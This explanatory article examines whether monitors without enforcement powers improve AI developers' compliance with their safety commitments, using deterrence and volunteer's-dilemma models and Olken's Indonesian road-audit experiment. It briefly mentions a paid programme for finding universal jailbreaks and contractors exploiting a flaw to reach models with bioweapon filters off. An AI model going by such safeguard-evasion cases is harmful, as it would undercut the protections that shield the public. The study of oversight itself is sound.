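# Effectiveness of community monitoring of AI developers without enforcement powers

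## Monitors who can look and report but not punish

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many public safety claims. They state which tests they ran before releasing a model, which safeguards are running, and what they will do if a later model turns out to be dangerous. Researchers, journalists, campaign groups, users and the developers' own employees do much of the work of checking whether these claims are true, but none of them can order a company to do anything, fine it or prosecute it.

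Monitoring without the power to punish is much older than AI. Villagers check the accounts of a road project, patients score their clinic, and people who live near a factory report its smoke. Development researchers file most of it under "social accountability", a term used loosely. The political scientist Fox (2014) lists citizen monitoring under it, alongside access to public information, complaint channels and participatory budgeting. Most of the evidence on whether such monitoring changes behaviour comes from that literature and from work on pollution and workplaces.

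### From breach to correction

Suppose an organisation breaks a rule. Before anything gets better, somebody has to notice, somebody has to report it, somebody with power over the organisation has to respond, and the organisation has to change what it does. The chance that a breach leads to a correction is the product of the four steps:

P(correction) = P(notice) × P(report, given notice) × P(response, given report) × P(change, given response)

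If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of happening, one breach in sixteen leads to a correction. Monitors without enforcement powers work on the first two steps. Doubling the chance that somebody notices a breach doubles the chance that it is corrected, but that chance is zero if nobody ever responds.

A board, a large customer, an investor or the organisation's own management can act on a monitor's report, as can a court or regulator. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received a tip from an outsider who had no enforcement powers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company confirmed that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a working access key, and had used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes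 of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Noticing the problem took longer, as the route had already been open for several weeks.

Researchers disagree about how much the third step depends on punishment. In *Social Accountability*, Fox (2015) reread the evaluations of citizen monitoring and found more promising results where governments also had the capacity to respond. Fox wrote that "voice needs teeth to have bite", but added that teeth may not bite without voice. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), a review of 35 cases by a body that supports such projects, found limited empirical evidence that sanctions were the key. It identified five routes to change: actual punishment, the threat of formal punishment, the threat of action by a state watchdog, lawsuits with help from legal aid groups, and "naming and shaming". Three of the five openly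 rely on an official or a court, so the two positions are closer than they look. A sanction may influence behaviour even if nobody uses it. The prospect of exposure can also prevent a breach if the organisation's expected loss from exposure is at least as large as its gain from breaking the rule.

### Outsiders, staff and auditors

Monitors differ in what they can see, what they risk by speaking, and who has to listen.

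An outside monitor sees what the public sees, namely the documents a developer publishes and the behaviour of its product. Monitors can sometimes learn quite a lot from these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a programme that pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a whole subject. More than 100 hackers take part each month, after signing a non-disclosure agreement. But the reasoning behind a developer's overall verdict on risk can be harder to assess. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of the company's second such report, a 186-page document from August, found many of the later claims hard to evaluate as an outsider.

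Outsiders usually risk less than employees do, but they are also the easiest to ignore. In August 2026, US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic with questions about incidents in its test environments. Anthropic's reply skipped one of the questions, and Casar's office could only ask it again in a follow-up letter.

A staff monitor, meaning an employee or contractor, can see internal documents, conversations and code, but risks their job by using them. Who must listen depends mostly on what the company has promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to showing unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, accepting anonymous reports of breaches through more than one recipient, investigating promptly, giving the board quarterly updates and protecting people who report breaches from retaliation. These commitments give staff real channels, but they are also safety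 claims made in a voluntary policy, so someone has to check that the company keeps them.

Top-down auditors belong to an authority or are appointed by one, and they have a right to enter sites and read records. The audited organisation cannot simply decline to answer, and the authority can usually act on the findings. AI developers face very little auditing of this kind. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that outside assessment of whether developers follow their own safety policies has been limited so far, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

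Developers instead invite outsiders to review their work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on the automation of research in Anthropic's February report. It published one opinion of the text it first received and another that took into account the changes it expected in the public version. For most purposes, an invited reviewer is an outside monitor with better access. It may see nearly everything an auditor would, and may well get a text improved, but the developer decides what it sees. Under its own policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report both covers models above a high capability threshold and omits information readers would need to judge it, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one. The policy also provides for a roughly yearly check by a third party, limited to "procedural compliance,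 not substantive outcomes".

### What developers publish

Outside monitors mostly work from three types of material. The most general is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

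The core of most frameworks is an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The frameworks vary in what they commit developers to do. METR found that all twelve provide for deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

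A system card is narrower. It is published with a particular model and reports the developer's pre-release tests, basic facts about training, and known limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, compares that model's risks with those of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model already in general use. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published periodic risk reports covering the whole company, including models it runs only internally and the safeguards around them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, welcomes these reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

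The third type is the voluntary commitment, a pledge that a company makes alone or with others, such as the Seoul agreement. Seventeen Chinese companies made a joint set of pledges in December 2024, and at least 20 developers have filed public reports under a G7 scheme. Some of these commitments are becoming mandatory, since laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish a framework.

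Some claims in these documents are easy to check. For example, Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". The version of the policy that introduced these reports took effect on 24 February 2026. The first report appeared that month and the second on 14 August, so anyone can confirm from the dates that the company kept its promise.

Anthropic runs filters that block its models from helping with biological weapons, and it exempts some vetted customers. In the February report, Anthropic named two large exemptions and stated that the others applied to "a few hundred total users". Six months later, the company disclosed a gap that it had not included in that count. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated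 about 133 million exchanges. No outsider could have found the gap by reading the report, and insiders would have had nearly as much difficulty, because the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

### What "improves compliance" means

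Compliance is how closely an organisation's conduct matches what it has promised or what the law requires. Monitoring improves compliance if the match is closer than it would have been without monitoring. Conduct is often hard to observe, so researchers and campaigners tend to count something easier to observe instead.

Complaint counts are the easiest of these measures to misread. The number of complaints equals the number of breaches, times the share that people notice, times the share of noticed breaches that they report. If there are 100 breaches a year, and people notice 20% of them and report 25% of those, there will be 5 complaints. If a monitoring scheme then cuts breaches to 80 but raises the share noticed to 40% and the share reported to 50%, complaints rise to 16 even though conduct has improved. With other numbers, complaints could also rise while conduct got worse.

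Attendance is a flawed measure of monitoring because a meeting about a road budget may be full without anyone asking where the money went. Scores are a better measure, but only of what is scored. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and estimated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. A company could achieve much of that increase by rewriting its framework, and its score would be the same whether or not its practice improved.

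Monitoring is also harder when the organisation writes its own rules, as AI developers largely do. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed ones. That may have been the right decision, but such a change raises measured compliance even if every test happens on the same day as before. Anthropic's framework had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year, so a monitor has to check which version was in force at the time and whether the new rule is weaker than the old one. However, GovAI fairly points out that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

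### Reading the evidence

In a **randomised experiment**, researchers choose at random who gets the treatment. They might take 200 clinics, draw 100 by lottery, and have patients monitor those. If clinics volunteered instead, the ones that did would probably already be better run, and researchers who simply compared them with the rest would mistake that difference for an effect of the monitoring.

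The other 100 clinics are the **control group**. They carry on as usual and provide an estimate of what would have happened at the monitored clinics without monitoring. If a government salary increase reduces absenteeism everywhere, the difference between the two groups excludes that drop.

A **percentage point** is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If staff are absent on 30% of visits in the control group and on 24% in the monitored group, monitoring has cut absence by 6 percentage points. It is also correct to call this a 20% cut, since 6 is a fifth of 30, but that sounds more impressive.

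A result is **statistically significant** if chance alone would rarely produce it. Two random groups would rarely come out identical even if monitoring did nothing, so researchers calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found. By convention, they call the result significant if the answer is below 5%. Suppose inspectors visit each clinic once and find staff absent at 30 of 100 control clinics and 24 of 100 monitored ones. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. With 1,000 clinics in each group and the same percentages, it would do so about one time in 400. A result that is not significant may therefore mean that monitoring failed or only that the study was too small to tell, and a significant result may still reflect a small effect.

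There are too few AI developers for a randomized trial of monitoring to detect even a large effect reliably. Twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025. If a lottery assigned six of them to close outside monitoring, and five of those six kept their promises compared with one of the other six, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Developers also watch one another, so monitoring some would soon affect the rest. The available evidence on AI developers is mainly of other types, which have different limitations.

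Fox observes that field experiments on citizen monitoring test limited interventions, often built on optimistic assumptions about what information alone can do. If handing out leaflets fails, that is weaker evidence against a long campaign with allies in government than against leaflets.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Whether one form of monitoring changed conduct in the places that tried it, and by how much | Other settings, and longer or broader campaigns |
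| Comparison of firms or periods without a lottery | Whether conduct shifted when monitoring arrived | Anything else that arrived at the same time may explain the shift |
| Case study | That the chain from breach to correction ran at least once, or which step failed | How often this happens; breaches that nobody noticed leave no case to study |
| Scorecard | What companies have put in writing, and how they compare | Whether they do it |
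| Staff survey | What employees report having seen, and what they expect they would do | What they do when their job is at stake |
| A company's own disclosure | Breaches that no outsider could have seen | Breaches the company missed or left out |

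## Theory: free-riding, capture and what makes exposure deter

### The deterrence condition

An organisation that considers breaking a rule can weigh what it would gain against what it would risk. Let G be the gain from the breach. With probability p somebody exposes it, and the organisation then loses R through publicity alone, as customers leave or good staff resign. With probability q an authority takes up the exposed case and imposes a penalty F. The expected loss is pR from publicity plus pqF from punishment, so the breach does not pay if

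p(qF + R) ≥ G

Of the four steps from breach to correction, p covers noticing and reporting, while q covers an official response.

In an invented example, a developer could gain $20 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early. If exposed, it would lose $15 million from the publicity and face a one-in-ten chance that an authority would impose a $100 million penalty. Exposure would therefore cost it $25 million on average, so the developer has a financial reason to run the test only if it puts the chance of exposure at 80% or more. If the authority acted in two exposed cases out of ten, about 57% would be enough. With no authority, the developer would skip the test even if exposure were certain, because the $20 million gain would exceed the $15 million loss.

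Monitors without enforcement powers can raise p by looking harder and reporting more. They have some influence over R, since a report does more damage if it reaches large customers. They have less influence over q, because they can give an authority evidence that makes a case easier to bring, but the authority decides whether to bring it. They can change F only by persuading lawmakers, and G depends mostly on the market. Because p multiplies qF + R, the same increase in p deters more where qF + R is large. That fits Fox's finding that citizen monitoring looked more promising where governments could respond.

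Evidence from Brazil, where the government audited municipalities chosen at random, suggests that qF is important. J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, reports that municipalities audited in the past had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption than those that had not been audited. The researchers' modelling suggests that the audits worked mainly by raising the legal costs that politicians expected. That explanation depends on the model, though, and the auditors had state backing.

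The condition simplifies by treating the organisation as a single actor that cares about expected money and estimates p correctly. In a real company, a manager may collect the bonus for an early release while shareholders pay the fine. The condition also assumes that the organisation keeps G after exposure, and deterrence would be easier if exposure always meant giving the gain back. R may also shrink once scandals become routine.

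Raising the fine F requires no extra inspectors, but it can backfire when a case rests on reports from several potential victims (Pei and Strulovici 2019, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*). If the punishment is very large relative to the gain, an offender who has wronged one person becomes warier of wronging another, so a victim has reason to expect that the others have nothing to report. Each victim also wants to match the others, reporting only if they do. In the model, reports can then carry almost no information, and crime becomes likely. One of the remedies is a smaller punishment.

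### Who bothers to check

The condition takes p as given, but p depends on people spending time checking, and people can benefit from an exposed breach without having helped to expose it. The standard model of this kind of free-riding comes from *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985).

In the model, N people decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to act. Anyone who acts loses c. If at least one person acts, everybody receives b, including those who did nothing. If nobody acts, everybody gets zero. Since b is larger than c, anyone would act if they were sure nobody else would.

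A person who acts ends up with b − c for certain. A person who abstains gets b unless all the others abstain too. If everyone abstains with the same probability x, abstaining is worth b(1 − x^(N−1)) on average. People will only mix the two options if both are worth the same, so

b − c = b(1 − x^(N−1)), which gives x = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N abstain, which happens with probability x^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

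| Group size N | Each person abstains, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody acts, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody acts, c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | nearly 10% | nearly 50% |

The chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b, the ratio of the cost of acting to its benefit, as the group grows, but never exceeds it. When acting costs a tenth of the benefit, going from ten people to a thousand increases that chance by about two percentage points. Raising the cost to half the benefit increases it by about forty. The cost of checking therefore matters more for exposing breaches than the number of people who might do it.

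The model assumes that people are identical, care only about their own payoffs, know the costs and cannot coordinate, and that a single act always succeeds. It has other equilibria, in which one particular person acts and everyone else abstains, but a group usually needs some coordination to reach one. An official audit is similar to an extra volunteer who is almost sure to act, so by the same reasoning volunteers should monitor less once an audit is in place, an effect called crowding out.

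The assumption that b exceeds c is especially doubtful. An ordinary chatbot user might gain very little from the exposure of one skipped test, and finding it could take weeks of skilled work. If the cost exceeds the benefit for every individual, self-interested people never act, however many of them there are and however much they would gain in total. This is closer to the problem described by the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book on collective action is the usual starting point for the subject. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) quotes Olson's conclusion that larger groups fall further short of the ideal supply of any shared good and are less likely to obtain even a little of it. His main exception was a group in which one member gains enough to justify bearing the whole cost alone.

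Experiments support only one of the volunteer's dilemma's two predictions about group size. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), individuals do volunteer less in larger groups, but larger groups typically do not fail more often. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that "nobody acts" became rarer as groups grew. Some randomness in people's choices can explain this, because in a large enough group someone is likely to act. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game just once, in groups of three to about a hundred, and found that volunteering neither rose nor fell steadily with group size.

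The theory predicted behaviour even less well in an online workplace. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people to rate forum comments for hate speech, then asked whether they would rate another 30. If at least one member of a team agreed, the whole team got a bonus of €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300. In a team of 300, that means more than 150 volunteers when one would be enough. There was still some free-riding, since people volunteered more often when their pay depended only on their own work. But people who expected a colleague to volunteer were more willing to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Group size did matter when the experimenters told other workers that the extra ratings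 had no use beyond the bonus.

Some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave $10 to all but one member of each group and let any of them give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get nearly as much. They classed people who volunteered at the first possible instant, without waiting to see whether anyone else would, as "let-me-do-it" types. The share of such people ranged from 15% to 36%. If 15% of a population is like this, a random group of 20 would include at least one about 96% of the time. But when the cost of helping rose from $1 to $4, the share fell from 22% to 15% among anonymous donors, and from 36% to 19% when the experimenters named donors publicly.

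These results are encouraging for checks that take little effort and feel worthwhile, such as comparing the date of a risk report with the promised date. It is less clear how far they extend to checks that demand a large sacrifice. The volunteers in these experiments gave up a few dollars or some minutes of work, which is far less than risking a job. The results may also change when effort raises the chance of learning something but doesn't guarantee it. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* adapts the model to people who gather information in this way and finds that a larger group may be either more or less likely to succeed.

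### Unequal stakes and jobs too big for one person

Real monitors are rarely identical. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) analyzes what happens when acting is easier for one person than for another. Oddly, in the mixed equilibrium, the person who finds it harder is more likely to act. Suppose two people each gain 100 if either of them acts, but the strong player loses 10 by acting and the weak player loses 50. Each person's rate of abstaining has to leave the other indifferent between acting and abstaining, so the strong player abstains 50% of the time and the weak player only 10%. By the same logic, if three people see somebody drowning and only one of them can swim, the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

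Students at the University of Mannheim behaved more sensibly. The strong players abstained 5% of the time and the weak players 81%. This fits the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot communicate will settle on whichever solution stands out. Here, that solution is for the person with the lowest cost to act. If one strong and one weak player were paired at random from these answers, both would abstain about 4% of the time, compared with 15% for a pair of equals. A slight advantage made little difference in groups of five, where a player whose cost was 40 rather than 50 abstained 70% of the time, compared with 72% in a group of equals. Diekmann did not test a large advantage in groups of that size.

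Getting more benefit from monitoring has much the same effect as needing less effort to do it. An organisation that specialises in reading system cards has both advantages, since its staff already know the subject and its reputation depends on finding problems. Others can reasonably leave the job to it, but then there may be nobody else to catch what it misses.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many cases of groups that do monitor themselves, including villages that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations. Where farmers take turns with the water, the next in line waits nearby and watches the one who is finishing, because any overrun comes out of the next farmer's share. Watching takes almost no effort and benefits the watcher directly, so farmers have little reason to free-ride. Unlike monitors of AI developers,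 these groups could also impose penalties, usually small at first and heavier for repeat offenders. Ostrom's cases are therefore good evidence against the view that groups always fail, but weaker evidence that monitoring works without enforcement.

Some jobs need several volunteers. A regulator may ignore one complaint but act on three, or a journalist may want a second source. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) sets out a game in which the group benefits only if at least k people volunteer, and volunteers bear a burden even if too few come forward. Nobody volunteering is then a stable outcome, because anyone who volunteered alone would bear that burden without producing the benefit.

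Suppose a job needs three volunteers from a group of ten. One person's decision matters only if exactly two of the other nine volunteer. If those nine are all equally likely to volunteer, the chance of that is at most 31%. So if the burden of volunteering is more than 31% of the benefit, no common rate of volunteering above zero can last. If the job needs only one volunteer, a common rate above zero can last as long as the burden is smaller than the benefit.

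*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies large groups whose members know only their own costs. Without any organisation, success becomes almost certain as the group's size, N, increases if the number of volunteers required grows more slowly than N^(2/3), and impossible in large enough groups if it grows faster. At that threshold rate, a group a thousand times larger needs a hundred times as many volunteers.

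An organisation can help even if it cannot pay or force anyone. In Battaglini and Palfrey's version, the organisation asks who is willing to take part. If too few say yes, it cancels the project and nobody loses anything. If enough do, it draws lots to choose exactly the number needed. Those chosen have good reason to act, since each knows that the others will and that the project fails if any one of them doesn't. A joint letter that is published only after enough employees have signed works similarly. Battaglini and Palfrey find that such an organisation can work well for groups of up to at least several thousand people. At the scale of a nation, it can fail almost as badly as having no organisation, and they conclude that very large societies need institutions that can coerce people.

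### How the monitored take over the monitoring

The people with the largest stake in a monitoring scheme are often those it is meant to check, so they will attend meetings even when everyone else is free-riding. This is one route to elite capture, in which they or their allies come to control the process.

The best-known formal account of capture, Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), models an election in which two parties compete for informed voters, who look at policies, and uninformed voters, who respond to campaign spending. Some of the rich pay into a lobby, which funds the parties according to their policies. Each party therefore gives the rich extra weight when it chooses a policy. This weight is the product of the share of rich people who contribute, the effect of campaign money on votes, and the party's chance of winning. If every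 voter is informed, campaign money has no effect and the extra weight is zero. Capture is worse when more of the poor are uninformed, when the rich are well organised, or when one party is nearly sure to win.

Bardhan and Mookherjee show that local bodies can be easier or harder to capture than national ones, whereas James Madison argued in the 1780s that they were easier. Local capture is worse if local voters know less or if the local rich are better organised. But local elections may also be harder to predict, which makes buying influence with the likely winner less attractive. Under realistic assumptions about campaign spending, decentralisation raises capture in very unequal districts and lowers it in more equal ones. A scheme run by the people closest to a problem may therefore be more or less prone to capture than a central one.

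One part of the mechanism seems to carry over from elections to safety claims. People who cannot judge a question themselves are open to influence from whoever pays to inform them. Few readers can tell whether a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons was sound, and most of what they know about it comes from the developer. Monitors who can interpret the test for the public reduce the developer's influence.

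Officials can capture a hearing by controlling who is invited to speak, without using bribes or threats. Suppose 40% of the people affected by a project are critics of it, and an official holds a hearing with five speakers. If the speakers are drawn at random from everyone affected, the chance of at least one critic is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. If the official draws them from a list on which only 10% are critics, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Reaching 92% from that list would take about 24 speakers. Attendance figures would be the same for both five-person hearings, and all the speakers may be honest.

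The change is large enough to undo deterrence. In the example of the skipped test, the company gained $20 million from the breach and lost $25 million if it was exposed. If one critic at a hearing is enough to expose the breach, the expected loss under random selection is $23 million, which exceeds the gain, so the company runs the test. With the official's list, the expected loss is only about $10 million, so the company skips it. A developer that chooses its own outside reviewers is in the official's position. Even if its reviewers are frank, the public cannot see whom it decided not to ask.

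### Reporting under threat

The risk of retaliation is much of what discourages insiders from acting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) explain in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that promising to keep a reporter's name secret may not remove this risk. Their model has three parties: an agent who may misbehave, a monitor who sees the misbehavior and can report it, and a principal who can intervene but cannot verify the report. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

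If investigators act only on complaints, any visit shows that somebody complained. Where only one employee was in a position to know, the visit identifies that person. A threat of retaliation is also easy for the monitored agent to make, because if it works, the employee keeps quiet and the agent never has to carry it out. Outsiders cannot then distinguish an office with frightened staff from one with nothing to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an investigator who responds too closely to reports will stop receiving them.

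The remedy is to make visits depend less on complaints. Imagine 100 workplaces, at 25 of which an employee complains. Investigators visit each of those 25 with a probability of 60% and each of the other 75 with a probability of 20%. On average they make 30 visits, 15 of them to places where nobody complained, so a visited workplace is as likely as not to have had a complaint. A complaint raises the chance of a visit from 20% to 60%, so if the agent retaliates after every visit, it adds 40 percentage points to the risk of retaliation. It would add 100 if investigators visited all the places with complaints and no others. Threatening retaliation also becomes riskier for the agent. Even if the employee says nothing, there is a 20% chance of a visit, after which the agent must either punish a loyal worker or show that the threat was empty.

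Under this protection, 10 of the 25 complaints in the example lead to no visit, and some of those may concern serious misconduct. Investigators could follow up every complaint and still keep even odds that any given visit was prompted by one if they visited a third of the other workplaces too, but that would take 50 visits rather than 30. It would also protect reporters less, since a complaint would add 67 percentage points to the chance of a visit. Unprompted visits do provide information about workplaces where nobody dares to complain. Field tests of protected reporting are needed to show how much employees respond to these visit policies.

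Outside monitors cannot send investigators, but their questions can give a source away in the same way. If a journalist asks a developer about a skipped test only after a leak, the developer can infer that someone leaked the information. A group that regularly sends every developer the same detailed list of questions protects its sources better, because a question prompted by a tip looks like all the others. This requires a lot of routine correspondence, much of which will turn up nothing.

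## Village meetings against government audits: the Indonesian road experiment

Free-riding and capture are reasons to expect little from volunteer monitors. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested how much these problems matter and whether auditors do better, using a trial in 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to build a road with public money. One lottery decided which villages would certainly face a government audit, and another decided which would get help bringing ordinary people to the meetings where officials account for the money. The audits reduced theft. Higher attendance at the meetings made little difference on average, though it did reduce theft in some circumstances.

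### The roads and the existing checks

The roads were part of a national programme that paid for projects in about 15,000 villages a year. A typical village received $8,800, more than the average village's annual budget, and used the money to surface a dirt track with sand, rocks and gravel so that it was passable in the rainy season. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and ran the project without contractors.

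Team members could steal in two main ways. They could agree with a supplier to list more rock on the receipt than the truck delivered. They could also bill the project for the wages of people who had worked for free, since donating labour to public works was customary.

The programme already had some protection against this. The team received its money in three instalments, and before the second and third it had to explain its spending at an open village meeting and get the meeting's approval. Only 30 to 50 people came, out of about 2,500 adults, and most of them belonged to the village elite. The government's development audit agency, BPKP, also inspected about 4% of projects. The experiment therefore compared more participation with more auditing in a programme that already had a little of both. The villagers also had some power, since a meeting could in principle hold up the next instalment.

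### Three treatments

In the audit villages, the chance of an audit rose from 4% to 100%. Olken's staff announced this after the budget was final but before anyone had bought materials, and a letter from BPKP later confirmed it. The auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, to show the threat was real, and every audit village after construction ended. They checked the books, inspected the site and read their findings aloud at a special village meeting. Officials risked embarrassment, the loss of future projects and, in theory, prosecution.

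In the second treatment, villages received 300 or 500 extra invitations before each of the three accountability meetings, enough for about half the households. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, usually a written one. The village head normally sends the invitations and can fill the room with supporters.

In the third treatment, an anonymous comment form came with each invitation. Villagers could return it to a sealed box at a school or shop, and a member of the research staff read out a summary at the meeting. A further lottery decided who distributed the invitations and the forms. In some villages schoolchildren took them home, and in others the neighbourhood heads, who had ties to the village government, handed them out.

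The experiment randomly assigned audits by subdistrict, because officials might expect auditors visiting the next village to inspect theirs too. It randomly assigned the participation treatments by village. The two assignments were independent and produced six groups, one for each combination of treatments, with between 93 and 114 villages in each.

### Digging up the road

Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along each road. They measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel and multiplied by the road's length and width to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village, and asked workers which tasks had been paid and at what wage. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the team's accounts, item by item. Because those accounts had to cover all the money the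 village had received, any theft had to appear in the difference between the two. Villagers did not know about the digging until the engineers arrived, so they could not prepare for it.

Some material is lost without being stolen. For example, sand blows off trucks and gravel sinks between the rocks. To find out how much loss to allow for, Olken built four 60-metre test roads from carefully measured materials, and engineers later measured the roads by the same method. The estimated overall level of theft depends on these allowances, but the estimated differences between groups depend on them much less, since the same allowances apply to every village.

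Missing spending is measured as the natural logarithm of the reported cost minus the natural logarithm of the estimated cost. If a team reports $8,000 and the engineers estimate that the road cost $6,400, 20% of the reported money is missing and the measure gives 22%. These figures are close enough that Olken treats the results as percentages. On average, about 24% of spending was missing.

### Why the audits worked, and why they did not work better

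Missing spending was 27.7% in villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in villages with them, a cut of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. When Olken included the culverts and retaining walls built alongside the roads, the gap was 9.1 points, which chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. Most other calculations gave similar results, although one gave a cut of only 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

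The engineers finished measuring before the final round of audits began, and villages that had already had an early visit did no better than those still waiting. Theft therefore fell because people expected an audit, not because auditors made them correct anything. This is the kind of deterrence that the condition p(qF + R) ≥ G describes.

But almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew for certain that auditors were coming. Even when an audit was certain, it was far from certain to expose theft. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were with paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing procedure, and 17% had too few receipts. In one case there was no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which is suspicious but does not prove that anyone stole them. The auditors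 had enough evidence for a prosecution in very few cases, if any.

Administrative records still helped predict missing spending, which was 5.5 points lower in villages that scored one standard deviation higher on the auditors' administrative checklist. The auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road did not predict it. This is mildly encouraging for audits that cover only procedure, such as the yearly outside check that Anthropic's policy provides for. However, a ledger is much more closely connected to stolen gravel than most safety paperwork is to the risk from a model.

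Prosecution was so unlikely that officials must have feared something else, and Olken points to public exposure. He found that audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, missing spending fell to an estimated 6%. Election dates were not assigned by lottery, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, but it suggests that the loss from publicity, R, accounted for much of the audits' effect and the official penalty, F, for rather little.

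That makes the experiment a weaker argument for punishment than it first appears. The auditors brought expertise, guaranteed access and a public report, all of which monitors without enforcement powers could in principle have. But the auditors also had state backing, and officials they caught stealing often had to return the money in public. No group of villages received a public report from inspectors who had the same access but no state backing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that backing from the effects of expertise, access and public reporting.

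It is less clear how much the result depended on the auditors' integrity. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, many people considered the audit agency, BPKP, corrupt, yet its audits worked. BPKP at least answered to the government, whereas many companies choose and pay their own auditors. Olken also warns that the experiment was short, and that officials who met the same auditors every year might learn to bribe them.

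As a side effect of the audits, more of the road jobs went to officials' families. The auditors did not look at who was hired. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. Those are large increases, given that about 30% of all households had someone working on the road. Officials may have replaced theft with favouritism, or they may have hired people they trusted to build a road that would pass inspection. Olken leans towards favouritism, partly because relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, but does not consider the matter settled. An AI developer audited on one kind of test could similarly cut corners on another that the auditor doesn't examine.

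### Fuller meetings

The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40%. Nearly all of the additional people were ordinary villagers, whose attendance rose from 16 to 29. On average, fewer than one ordinary villager spoke at a meeting, and the invitations raised that number by about 0.3. Villagers commented more readily in writing, returning about 140 completed forms for each meeting, with slightly more praise than criticism.

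Both treatments raised the share of meetings that discussed a possible case of corruption by nearly 3 percentage points, to about 50% more than in the other villages. Only 3% of meetings took what Olken classed as a serious step, such as replacing a supplier or official, agreeing that someone should return money, or asking for an outside audit. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 points, while invitations alone had no effect.

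Villages with forms discussed corruption no more often than villages with invitations alone, although the forms were meant to let people who were afraid to speak report problems nobody had mentioned. Olken suggests that villagers instead learned from the forms how many others were unhappy, which made them more willing to side with somebody who challenged the team.

The table gives the change in missing spending under each treatment, in percentage points, from the simplest version of the calculation.

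| Treatment | Road as a whole | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

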